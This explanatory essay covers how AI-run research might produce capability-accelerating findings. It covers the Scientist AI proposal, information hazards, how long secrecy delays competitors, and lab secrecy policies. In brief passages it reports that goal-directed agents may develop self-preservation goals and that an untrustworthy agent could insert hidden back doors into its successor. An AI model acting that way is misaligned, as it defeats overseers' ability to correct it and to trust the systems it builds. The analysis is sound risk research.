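# Capability-accelerating findings as hazardous knowledge in AI-run AI research

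## What a Scientist AI is and when a finding counts as hazardous

Machine-learning researchers study, mostly through experiments, how to build AI systems and how those systems behave. AI systems now do part of this research, including proposing experiments, writing and running the code, and interpreting the results. Some of their findings make AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. Such a finding can be both useful and risky, because anyone who learns it can use it, including developers who take few precautions.

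A research AI is any AI system that proposes, runs or interprets machine-learning experiments. In a hypothetical case, its operator, the organisation that runs it, wants to test a safety method, an extra stage of training that should make a language model report its uncertainty honestly. The research AI varies parts of the procedure one at a time to learn which ones matter. One run presents the training examples in a different order and reaches the same performance with half the compute. This change is unrelated to honesty and would probably work on other models.

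The operator can now run twice as many safety tests on the same budget, but a competitor who read about the trick could train a stronger model without spending more. Should the research AI treat the result as hazardous knowledge, roughly as a virologist might treat a way of making a virus spread more easily? The answer affects which experiments the AI proposes, what the operator does with the results, and who hears about them.

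### The Scientist AI proposal

The question is especially sharp for Scientist AI, a proposed design for an AI researcher that is meant both to be safe and to help with AI research. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) offered it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. Companies train agents by having them imitate people or by rewarding them for results. Bengio and his colleagues argue that either method can produce unintended goals, including self-preservation.

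A Scientist AI has two parts. The world model generates theories that could explain the observed data and gives each one a weight. For a theory T and data D, the weight follows Bayes' rule:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L(T))

Here P(D | T) is the probability of seeing the data if the theory is true, and L(T) is the length of the theory in bits. Short theories that fit the data get most of the weight; ten extra bits cut a theory's prior weight by a factor of 1,024.

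The inference machine answers questions. It takes a question X and a candidate answer Y, and returns the probability of Y, averaged over all the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D), summed over T

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and one gives a 40% chance of an accident while the other gives zero. A Scientist AI averages the two and answers 20%. An ordinary neural network could settle on either theory and report its figure with too much confidence. Nobody can compute the full average over theories for interesting questions, so a neural network has to approximate it. The design also distinguishes "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so the system can learn from human text without taking every claim in it as fact.

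Bengio and his co-authors break agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for one outcome over another). A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed, while a classifier that only learns the frequencies in its data is not. On their account, dangerous agency requires all three components. The Scientist AI is "non-agentic" in the sense that it is intelligent but has no goals and can only give probabilities. It also keeps no memory between queries, so the same question in the same context gets the same answer.

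This describes the component, but a user can still build an agent from it. The paper explains how the user can repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, and include the new observations in the next question.

A later paper from the same group, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), is more directly relevant to hazardous findings. It describes a Predictor whose outputs depend only on its prior, its class of models and its data, not on the consequences of its answers. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a release from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio directs the research, presents this as central to the safety case, because a system that gains nothing from the effects of its answers has no reason to manipulate anyone.

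A Scientist AI's Predictor cannot withhold a finding because of what people might do with it. It can estimate how likely a training trick is to help careless developers, but that estimate cannot affect its answer to a different question about the trick. The withholding has to happen in what *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls the deployment layer, which sits between the Predictor and the outside world and can release an answer, withhold it, or check it against a guardrail first. So for a Scientist AI, treating a finding as hazardous means having a rule in that layer, and people have to write the rule. With an agentic research AI, the developer can also train the model itself to judge which findings to withhold.

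The full Scientist AI remains a research plan. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the methods for approximating the weights over theories had worked only in narrow domains, on theories short enough for a small network to generate, and that nobody had yet shown how to scale them up. The Scientist AI is easy to confuse with the AI Scientist, which has a nearly opposite design. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes the latter as an autonomous agentic system that takes a project from first idea to publication.

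### Three uses, one of them capability research

Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for a Scientist AI. It could help human scientists make discoveries faster, such as in medicine. It could act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. It could also serve as a research tool for building smarter AI systems, up to superintelligence, more safely than agents could.

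They defend the last of these by arguing that an untrustworthy agent helping to design its successor might insert back doors that no human reviewer could spot. A system without goals has no motive to do so. They would ask such a system whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent with assured safety and, if so, how. Their reason for wanting one is defence, since other people might build a rogue system and treaties may not stop them.

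So capability research is part of the plan, and a flat rule against producing anything that makes AI more capable would remove one of the system's three purposes. Later statements have a different emphasis. In its job advertisements, LawZero describes the corresponding aim as understanding AI risks and how to avoid them, and doesn't mention building smarter systems. According to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio now wants companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI. Someone can hold that view and still want to know whether safe superintelligence is possible. But a good answer to how it could be built would be among the most consequential capability findings anyone could make.

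Capability findings can also turn up when nobody is looking for them, because of how the system would choose experiments. The 2025 proposal has it favour experiments with high information gain, the amount by which a result should reduce uncertainty over the competing theories. For an experiment e with possible outcomes o:

gain(e) = H(T | D) − E[ H(T | D, o) ]

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, in bits, and E is the average over outcomes. In the opening example, suppose the research AI gives equal weight to two theories, that the order of the training examples matters and that it does not. An experiment that settles the question is worth exactly one bit, whether or not the answer also halves the cost of training. Bengio and his colleagues would have people carry out the experiments and would add a guardrail against dangerous or unethical ones, but somebody still has to decide whether "dangerous"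 covers a cheaper way to train a model.

### Information hazards

The usual starting point for that decision is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may do harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". Unpublished results count because possible spread is enough, so the training trick is already a potential hazard while it sits in a log file on the operator's servers.

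Calling a finding hazardous does not settle how to respond to it. Bostrom catalogued the ways information can do harm without weighing those harms against the benefits. He thought that in many cases the best response is to do nothing, because the information's benefits far outweigh its harms and ignorance has dangers of its own. When a response does make sense, he pointed out, an alternative to secrecy is to put less effort into discovering certain things. For a research AI, that would mean proposing different experiments.

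His catalogue includes information that harms the person who learns it, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. It also includes information that doesn't harm that person, and may benefit them, but leaves everyone else worse off as it spreads. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wanted separate words for the two. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022), he imagined a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. The average person might gain from knowing the secret, since they could sell it, but society would prefer that nobody knew it. Yudkowsky settled on "exfohazard" for this second kind, and some forum writers have adopted the word. One reply objected that people in biodefence already use "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense and should be allowed to keep it.

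A capability finding does harm when it spreads to developers who will use it without adequate safeguards. A developer who learns a training trick saves money. Many people therefore have a reason to seek out such findings and nobody has a private reason to avoid them, so self-interest does nothing to contain them. *Can knowledge hurt you?*, a forum essay that uses "exfohazard" in Yudkowsky's sense, applies the term to information that lets someone do harm through incompetence as well as malice. Incompetence matters here because the worry about AI developers is mostly that they will be careless.

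### What counts as a capability-accelerating finding

A capability-accelerating finding is a result that lets someone build a more capable AI system, or an equally capable one sooner or with less computing power. The reordered training data is an example of a better training method. A saving of this kind readily turns into capability, because a developer that can train the same model for half the money can spend the full budget on a bigger one. Bengio and colleagues observe that larger networks, more data and more computation when answering have brought steady improvement over the last decade.

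Another kind of finding makes a finished model cheaper to run. The same hardware can then run more copies, or let each copy work longer on a problem, so some tasks that were too expensive become feasible, even though what the model can do in a single attempt hasn't changed.

Evidence that an approach works is the least obvious kind of hazardous finding, since it may contain no method. Bostrom noted that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to try it and succeed. Competitors who learned only that some unusual architecture keeps improving with scale would have a better idea of where to use their computing power, and published failures also help them rule out approaches. Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

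### How it differs from a weapon recipe

Findings like these lead to harm less directly than weapon designs do, so weapons are a poor model for them. Bostrom's examples of hazardous data are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint for a thermonuclear bomb. Following the blueprint produces a weapon, whereas following a recipe for cheaper training produces a language model, or the model the developer was already going to build at a lower cost. The finding leads to harm only if a developer adopts it, builds a more capable system than it could otherwise have afforded, and releases or uses that system without adequate safeguards, and the system or its users then do damage.

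The ordinary benefits are also large, since cheaper training helps hospitals and universities as well as the safety team that made the discovery. A closer parallel in Bostrom's catalogue is a medical or agricultural advance that reduces infant mortality and so adds to overpopulation. He called this a development hazard, meaning harm that results when progress in a field gives people new capabilities, and he added that such a risk does not mean the advance is bad on balance.

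Much depends on who uses the finding. More computing power should bring a Scientist AI closer to the correct probabilities, according to its designers, while they expect the risk from agents to grow with the computing power behind them. If the training trick works for both designs, the same result makes one safer and the other more dangerous. (The claim about the Scientist AI is theoretical, since nobody has built one at scale.)

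The harm from releasing a finding also depends on how soon competitors would have discovered it themselves. Saving them three years is more dangerous than saving them a month, because safeguards may not have kept up. Bostrom described a military version of this problem, in which a country far ahead of its rivals may be unable to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond their level. Inventing faster then doesn't extend its lead and only hurries both sides towards more destructive wars. The danger of a pathogen sequence depends much less on timing, because one malicious person with a laboratory may be enough to cause harm, this year or in ten years.

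### Dangerous models and dangerous findings

A dangerous finding is something people can know, while a dangerous capability is something a model can do, such as breaking into computer networks or deceiving its users. Bostrom drew much the same distinction between an "artificial intelligence hazard", which comes from a program's own cognitive sophistication, and the knowledge that lets people build such a program. He classed that knowledge as a development hazard, alongside the physics that led to the atomic bomb.

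Hazardous findings and dangerous models need different precautions. An operator can restrict access to a dangerous model, train it to refuse certain requests, or delete it. These measures don't help with a two-sentence finding that a departing employee can remember. A model also doesn't have to be dangerous to produce a hazardous finding. A modest system that couldn't hack or deceive anyone might still come across the reordered training data, and tests of its capabilities would find nothing alarming. The effect would appear later, in models that other people train.

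## How a finding speeds up AI, and how long secrecy delays others

The reordered training data would have to pass further tests before it could affect anyone else's models. The first experiment probably used a small model, since those are cheap to train. The operator would repeat it on larger models, check that the saving still appears alongside the other techniques in its current training recipe, and eventually risk an expensive training run on it. That run might produce a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. Other developers could learn of the trick or discover it themselves at any point.

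### Cheap to discover, expensive to confirm

The early stages need little hardware. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, described their training in detail. All 36 concern pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation behind every model in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware. About half of the innovations would have been possible on eight H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. The Transformer, the network design that nearly all large language models now use, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight older chips.

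A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some still needed many chips for a short time.

The figures count only the experiments that reached the original papers. They leave out failed attempts and most of the later work that confirmed the ideas on bigger models, so the total computation was higher. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computation, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. For now, though, a competitor can do a lot of useful research without being detected. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

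Most findings fail when retested under controlled conditions or at a larger scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained a standard Transformer with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and 19 modified versions of it on the same data with the same settings. Published work had claimed that nearly all the modifications were improvements.

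Only two modifications convincingly beat the standard model on a set of 12 benchmarks after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Five were clearly worse. One of the two winners then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts, and the other had raised the average score by just 0.9 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues didn't retune the settings for each modification, so the results may understate a few of them. They also found that prediction error, which takes little compute to measure and is the usual yardstick during training, can mislead. One modification's prediction error was only 2.4% worse than the standard model's, but it scored 16 points lower on the benchmarks.

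Real savings can also shrink as models grow. Optimizers are the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, and papers introducing new ones often claim to match the standard optimizer, AdamW, in half the time. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW as carefully as its rivals and found speedups of at most 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters, falling to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Many of the claimed doublings came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW, whose speed the researchers could double by changing one setting. This result is disputed for Muon, a leading new optimizer. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimizer needs 48–52% of AdamW's computation and that the saving improves slightly as models grow.

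So the operator in the opening example shouldn't assume that its halved training cost will hold at larger scale. The compute multiplier might be 2 in a small run and 1.1 in a frontier model, or the effect might disappear.

### Findings that gain value with scale

A few findings may account for most of the historical progress in AI algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern Transformer, replaced one technique at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy. For most techniques, the increase was less than twofold. The techniques' benefits also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving over an LSTM, an older type of network, but the actual saving was 7.9-fold. How much computation a finding saves therefore depends on which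 other techniques a developer already uses, and a competitor using different ones may benefit less.

The researchers then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and about 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. They extrapolated this widening gap to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the amount of computation that the trend among notable models implies for 2023, and estimated that switching to Transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352 at that scale. The "Chinchilla" rule, a better way to balance model size against the amount of training data, added a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that the researchers reconstructed for 2012 to 2023.

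The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of computation. The figure of 352 is therefore much less certain than the finding that the Transformer's advantage grew over the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had fitted statistical models to data on real systems and found that scale-dependent effects were negligible, but its data were too noisy to rule them out, and a direct experiment is better evidence.

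If they are right, a research AI confined to small experiments could overlook the most important findings, because their benefit may look modest or negative until someone spends heavily on a test. A leak would also help some developers much more than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which a better algorithm adds nothing until its owner has enough computing power to exploit it. In that case, a careless developer with a small budget would gain little from learning about the algorithm early.

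### How fast algorithms improve

The value of a finding also depends on how fast the rest of the field is improving. A trick that halves the computation needed for training saves a competitor less time if other advances are about to halve it anyway. Researchers measure this background trend by how much less computation it takes each year to train a model to a given level of performance.

Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a gain of about 3 times a year. Epoch AI reports that a later recalculation with more data widened the 95% interval to between 1.5 and 64 times. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the gain more directly by training small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from various years between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, newer data reduced the computation needed by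 a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain was only 1.57 times a year. They expect that their small models missed some of the gains available at larger scales.

Epoch AI's post puts the rate much higher, at around 10 times a year, partly because it includes training after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason at length. Its author says this best guess might change from day to day.

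| Source | Yearly gain | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× (one standard deviation) | Public recipes and data, small models, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | No interval for the rate | Reconstruction from experiments and published estimates, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) | Pretraining of real models, 2012–2023 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | All training, a personal best guess |

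These figures measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters by imagining a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same efficient design, called mixture of experts. The series appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. Against an ordinary Transformer, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so they appear not to improve at all.

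*The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates that training becomes 3 to 60 times more efficient each year. Even the lower rates would let more people build a given system over time. The paper warns that developers may eventually be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small for governments to monitor. A finding could make this possible sooner without improving the best model.

### A simple model of the delay

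The following model is an illustration, meant to show roughly how much time secrecy could buy. It treats all the developers outside the operator as one competitor. Their effective compute is the computing power they have multiplied by the efficiency of their methods. Suppose that it grows by a factor g each year from a starting value E₀:

E(t) = E₀ × g^t

A finding with compute multiplier m raises effective compute by a factor of m at once. Without it, the competitor would need s years of ordinary growth to get the same increase, where g^s = m. Solving for s gives the finding's value in years:

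s = ln(m) / ln(g)

If the operator withholds the finding, the competitor makes it independently after the counterfactual lead time L. Secrecy can't cost the competitor more time than the finding was worth, and it stops working once the competitor has the finding anyway. For any level of capability that the competitor is heading towards:

delay ≤ min( ln(m)/ln(g), L )

If computing power grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, g = 15. Suppose also that a competitor takes four months to rediscover a finding, so L is about 122 days. A finding with m = 1.3 then equals 0.26/2.71 of a year of progress, or about 35 days, and withholding it could delay the competitor by at most that long. A finding with m = 3 equals about 148 days of progress, but withholding it could cause a delay of at most 122 days, because the competitor would have rediscovered it by then.

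The actual delay is often shorter. Suppose the competitor is six months from a dangerous capability without the finding, and that m = 3. If the operator publishes, the competitor reaches the capability in about 34 days. If the operator keeps the finding secret, the competitor rediscovers it on day 122 and immediately has enough effective compute to reach the capability. Secrecy therefore delays the competitor by 87 days.

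If the capability is instead two years away, secrecy gains nothing, because the competitor will have the finding from the fourth month onwards whatever the operator does and will reach the threshold on the same day either way. The exception is when progress compounds, for instance because better AI systems do more of the research. A few months' head start could then speed up everything that follows.

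The growth assumptions change the results less than one might expect. This table gives the value of a finding in days, before applying the limit set by L.

| Yearly growth g | m = 1.3 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (computing power 4×, algorithms 1.5×) | 53 | 141 | 224 |
| 10 | 42 | 110 | 174 |
| 15 (computing power 5×, algorithms 3×) | 35 | 93 | 148 |
| 50 (computing power 5×, algorithms 10×) | 24 | 65 | 103 |

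The second row uses the figure in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which multiplies gains from hardware, investment and algorithms to get 11.25 and rounds it down. Each finding is worth fewer days when overall progress is faster, because the competitor would make up the difference sooner by other means.

Changing L can matter more. If competitors would make the finding within a month, secrecy gives a lead of at most 30 days, however valuable the finding is. If they would take a year, the limit doesn't affect any entry in the table. For a very large finding, the lead depends almost entirely on L. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer made training about 77 times more efficient at 2017 computing budgets. At g = 15, a finding of that size is worth 1.6 years, but an operator that could hide it for only four months would gain at most four months.

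An operator that withholds all its findings as a standing policy can delay competitors for as long as the policy lasts, because new secrets replace the ones they rediscover. Suppose, implausibly, that one operator makes every algorithmic advance and that competitors match each one four months later. Competitors' computing power grows on schedule, but their algorithms are always four months behind. Algorithms contribute ln(3)/ln(15), or about 41%, of the growth in effective compute, so competitors reach each level of effective compute about 49 days later than they would with full publication. If the operator makes only a tenth of the advances, the lasting delay is about five days.

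The model assumes that a competitor can use a finding as soon as it learns of it, but in practice a pretraining trick has to wait for the next big training run. It also gives m the same value at every scale and in every recipe, which the experiments above contradict. Finally, it adds the finding on top of a trend that already includes many similar findings, so it probably overstates the effect of any one finding.

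### How quickly findings spread

The counterfactual lead time is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because nobody can observe how long a published finding would have stayed undiscovered if it had been kept secret. Published findings show how quickly competitors adopt a good idea once they know about it. In April 2024, researchers at Meta described multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several pieces of text ahead instead of one. Eight months later, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 with its own version. It must have adopted the idea earlier, since it had to train the model first. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, only five were DeepSeek's own.

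Muon has spread in a similar way. Its inventors described it in 2024, and by 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot was using a variant in its model Kimi K2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as later models that used it. Developers evidently adopted Muon despite the dispute over how much it saves.

A better guide to L would be a method that its inventor kept secret. OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, without publishing the training recipe. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek appeared to come close to matching it within months, with less training compute. That is consistent with an L of about four months, but it isn't a clean case of independent rediscovery, because OpenAI had shown everyone that the approach worked, the kind of hint Bostrom warned about. Epoch AI also suggests that DeepSeek may have relied on distillation,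 which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can give a competitor much of the benefit of a secret method without revealing the method itself.

Staff moves and leaks probably shorten L further, though by how much is hard to say. Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and therefore hard to secure, and he doubts that corporate security would stop a well-resourced state. He roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier research, and any of them may change employer. He gives no figures for how often secrets spread this way.

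There is also evidence that some advantages last. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effect of training compute on scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from the effects of progress shared by the whole field, the identity of the developer, and factors specific to each model. Shared progress over the period raised scores as much as using 7.5 times the compute would have. Some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others, mostly when building smaller models, but at the frontier compute explained 80–90% of performance.

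The 61-fold gap can't show that companies are able to keep secrets for years, because the method gives each developer a single average advantage for the whole period. A company that held on to one secret would look the same as a company that kept finding new ones while rivals copied the old. The advantage also includes good datasets and access to a stronger model to learn from. The individual estimates are odd as well. Microsoft comes out about 60 times more efficient than small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times, even though DeepSeek was then surprising its competitors with how cheaply it trained.

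The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is another rough indication of L. Scher puts the open community "perhaps several months" behind the frontier. The lag reflects several things besides secrecy. Open developers often have less computing power, so they may know a method for some time before they have enough to use it at full scale, which would make L shorter than the lag. If they catch up through distillation, they may match a model without knowing how its developer built it, which would make L longer than the lag.

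The delay from secrecy probably also varies by type of finding. Reordering the training data can be explained in a sentence, and several teams might try it in the same month. A better dataset takes longer to copy, because a competitor who hears about it still has to collect and filter the text. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that some improvements suit only one company's combination of models, hardware and software, and these may never spread.

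## How research organisations keep capability findings secret

Employees can remember a finding like the one about reordered training data, so some organisations that want to keep such findings secret have written rules about who may know them and who can release them.

### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of very capable AI. In November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares, then its executive director, said that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. He acknowledged that people normally expect a research nonprofit to do good by publishing.

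MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts, such as "optimisation", until people could discuss them without accidentally talking nonsense. It was also writing software to test new foundations for optimisation that would be easier to understand than today's neural networks. Soares didn't expect any of this to be useful in the near future for practical tasks like sorting cat pictures. He worried about what other people might eventually build on the ideas, and he used two analogies to explain why.

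One of Soares's examples was interval arithmetic. A computer normally stores a quantity as a single number with a small rounding error, whereas interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound. The square root of a number between 4 and 9, for instance, is between 2 and 3. Storing bounds doesn't make calculations faster, but it lets the user know how large the error can be. If MIRI's results turned out to be like interval arithmetic, Soares wanted to spread them as widely as possible.

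His other analogy was probability theory. It cannot classify an image by itself, and an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. If MIRI's concepts were like that, he was much less sure that publishing them would do good. Nobody can easily tell what a new concept will lead to in five or ten years, so he argued for holding results back, possibly for a very long time.

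In the opening example, the training stage for honesty looks like interval arithmetic, as long as it only tells users how far to trust the model. The reordered training data is an easier case than either analogy, because its effect on capabilities is immediate and measurable. MIRI's argument mainly concerns ideas whose effect on capabilities is remote and uncertain. Soares conceded that the argument is weaker if very powerful AI is close, because other researchers would then have little time to develop the ideas.

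He also gave a psychological reason. MIRI's researchers, himself included, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet examined. MIRI tried holding retreats and setting aside rooms where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a lengthy process and everyone's support. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and worry about its dangers only when somebody proposed publishing it.

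This is weak evidence that secrecy improves research, because it consists of people's reports about their own thinking, and Soares gives no measure of whether the ideas were any better. The rooms may also have helped simply by removing an audience. Soares compares them to start-ups that work in secret so they can concentrate.

Several of MIRI's other reasons have nothing to do with hazards. It was in a hurry, and writing for outsiders takes time. Soares also thought half-formed ideas were of little use to anyone else, much as Michael Faraday's laboratory notes were less useful than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them. An organisation that considered all its findings harmless could adopt the same rule for these reasons alone. Soares expected the policy to substantially hurt MIRI's recruitment and fundraising and reduce the feedback it received, but believed it would speed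 up MIRI's research overall.

### Conjecture's procedure

MIRI announced a principle and left the details open. Conjecture, a London company working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend), published a full procedure. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) applies to employees, interns and outside collaborators. It covers only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Staff should presume that five things are hazardous:

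1. leaking code that trains networks faster
2. leaking a new technique for doing so
3. leaking a specific new theory that leads to such techniques
4. revealing that Conjecture has used a published technique to speed up training
5. revealing that Conjecture is interested in using one.

The last two are surprising because the technique is already public. Conjecture's reason for secrecy is that the news would draw attention to the technique. When Zhao and colleagues retested published modifications, most showed no convincing gain. A competitor who learned which ones a capable laboratory had adopted could therefore skip much of the testing.

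When a project begins at Conjecture, its leader meets the company's "infohazard coordinator". They establish what information the project covers, where any of it already exists, who knows about it and who should. They then choose one of three disclosure levels. Secret information is for specific individuals, private information is for groups (such as Conjecture and another laboratory), and public information is for anyone. Conjecture prefers to avoid the private level because the boundaries of a group are vague.

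Anyone can ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. Under this rule, the honesty project would probably be secret from the start, before anyone had seen the effect of reordering the data.

Every secret or private project has an access document, which records who knows about it and which details they may share more widely. For a secret project, the document lists each person by name, including the coordinator. The team moves existing notes into a folder only its members can open, and from then on they talk rather than write where possible. They may tell colleagues only that they are working on something secret. If someone asks directly, they should admit that a secrecy policy applies and explain why.

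To bring in another person, a member consults the project leader and then informs the rest of the team. The coordinator, Connor Leahy, who is the company's chief executive, settles any objection and can veto someone the whole team supports. He also has access to every secret and private project, so the policy gives one person a lot of power. A second posted version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), differs mainly in defining his line of succession by office instead of by name.

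At Conjecture, releasing a finding takes more agreement than hiding it. Every member of a project and its coordinator must consent before the project moves from secret to private. Making it public requires every member's consent again, plus the agreement of a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. The first version of the policy named four researchers Conjecture was considering for that role, including Eliezer Yudkowsky.

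Requiring unanimous approval can block many harmless releases. If a project has five members and each independently has a 90% chance of approving a harmless release, all five would approve it with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The team would therefore block about four in ten harmless releases before anyone outside had looked at them. Conjecture defends the rule on the grounds that nobody can take back a harmful finding once it is public.

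Conjecture's employees sign nondisclosure agreements that repeat its secrecy policy, and anyone who deliberately leaks a secret, including a senior leader, is fired immediately. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, judges whether a leak was deliberate and must be open about the decision with everyone who knows the secret. If he is the suspect, the next person in line judges the case, and the company may bring in outsiders. Conjecture promises leniency for honest mistakes so that staff will report them quickly. It designed these rules to prevent accidents and relies on separate security measures to protect against spies.

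### The arithmetic of leaks

Conjecture restricts information even among its own employees because a secret gets harder to keep as more people learn it. If each of n people keeps a secret with probability p, and they do so independently, the probability that nobody leaks is:

P(no leak) = pⁿ

The middle column below gives Conjecture's own figures, for 30 people. The other columns use the same formula for a small project team and a larger company.

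| Chance that each person keeps the secret | 5 people | 30 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 37% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% | 0.003% |

The independence assumption probably makes the larger groups look worse than they are. Colleagues share training, habits and friends, so if one person at a company leaks, others there are more likely to leak too. Leaks then cluster in a few careless companies, and the chance of no leak is higher than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where either everyone keeps the secret or nobody does, 30 people are as likely to keep it as one person is.

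If each of 30 people is 99% likely to keep a secret, assuming that they leak independently makes only a moderate difference. The chance of at least one leak cannot exceed the sum of the 30 individual chances of 1%, so the chance of no leak must be at least 70% however the leaks are related. At 95% or 90% reliability there is no such minimum, and the chance of no leak could be anywhere from zero to the reliability of a single person. The arithmetic therefore supports keeping groups small, but the 21% and 4% calculated for 95% and 90% reliability are poor forecasts. Conjecture offers no evidence on how reliable people are.

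The formula also leaves out time. Conjecture remarks that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years, and many capability findings may only need to stay secret for a few months. Suppose that each person has a 95% chance of keeping the secret for one year, and that the risk of a leak is constant. Thirty people then have a 21% chance of keeping the secret for the year, but a 60% chance of keeping it for four months. If competitors would make the finding themselves after four months, as in the earlier example, they would learn nothing new from a later leak.

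Dividing information into many small secrets would further shrink the group that knows each one, but people lose track of what they may say to whom. Conjecture therefore classifies whole projects and code repositories where it can. This keeps the number of secrets manageable, but it also hides some harmless material.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies that train frontier models have said much less about their rules. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement from March 2023, divides the company's research into three areas. One is capabilities research, which makes AI systems better at any sort of task and includes work on efficiency, so the reordered training data would belong there. Anthropic generally doesn't publish this work because it does not want to speed up capabilities progress. The other two areas are new methods for training models to be helpful, honest and harmless,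 and the study of whether those methods work.

A finding's research area doesn't determine whether it is safe to publish. Anthropic counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as safety research, but it makes models easier to sell as well as better behaved. Work that only examines existing models can also help developers. Stanford researchers said that research into the inner workings of neural networks inspired their 2023 design for Hyena, a possible rival to the Transformer that needs less computation for long texts.

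When a reader raised these cases, a member of Anthropic's staff replied that the company does not regard any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and hard cases go through a formal review. He would not explain in detail what the company considers safe because he thought it would be irresponsible. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the reviewers weigh benefit against risk or how often they block a paper.

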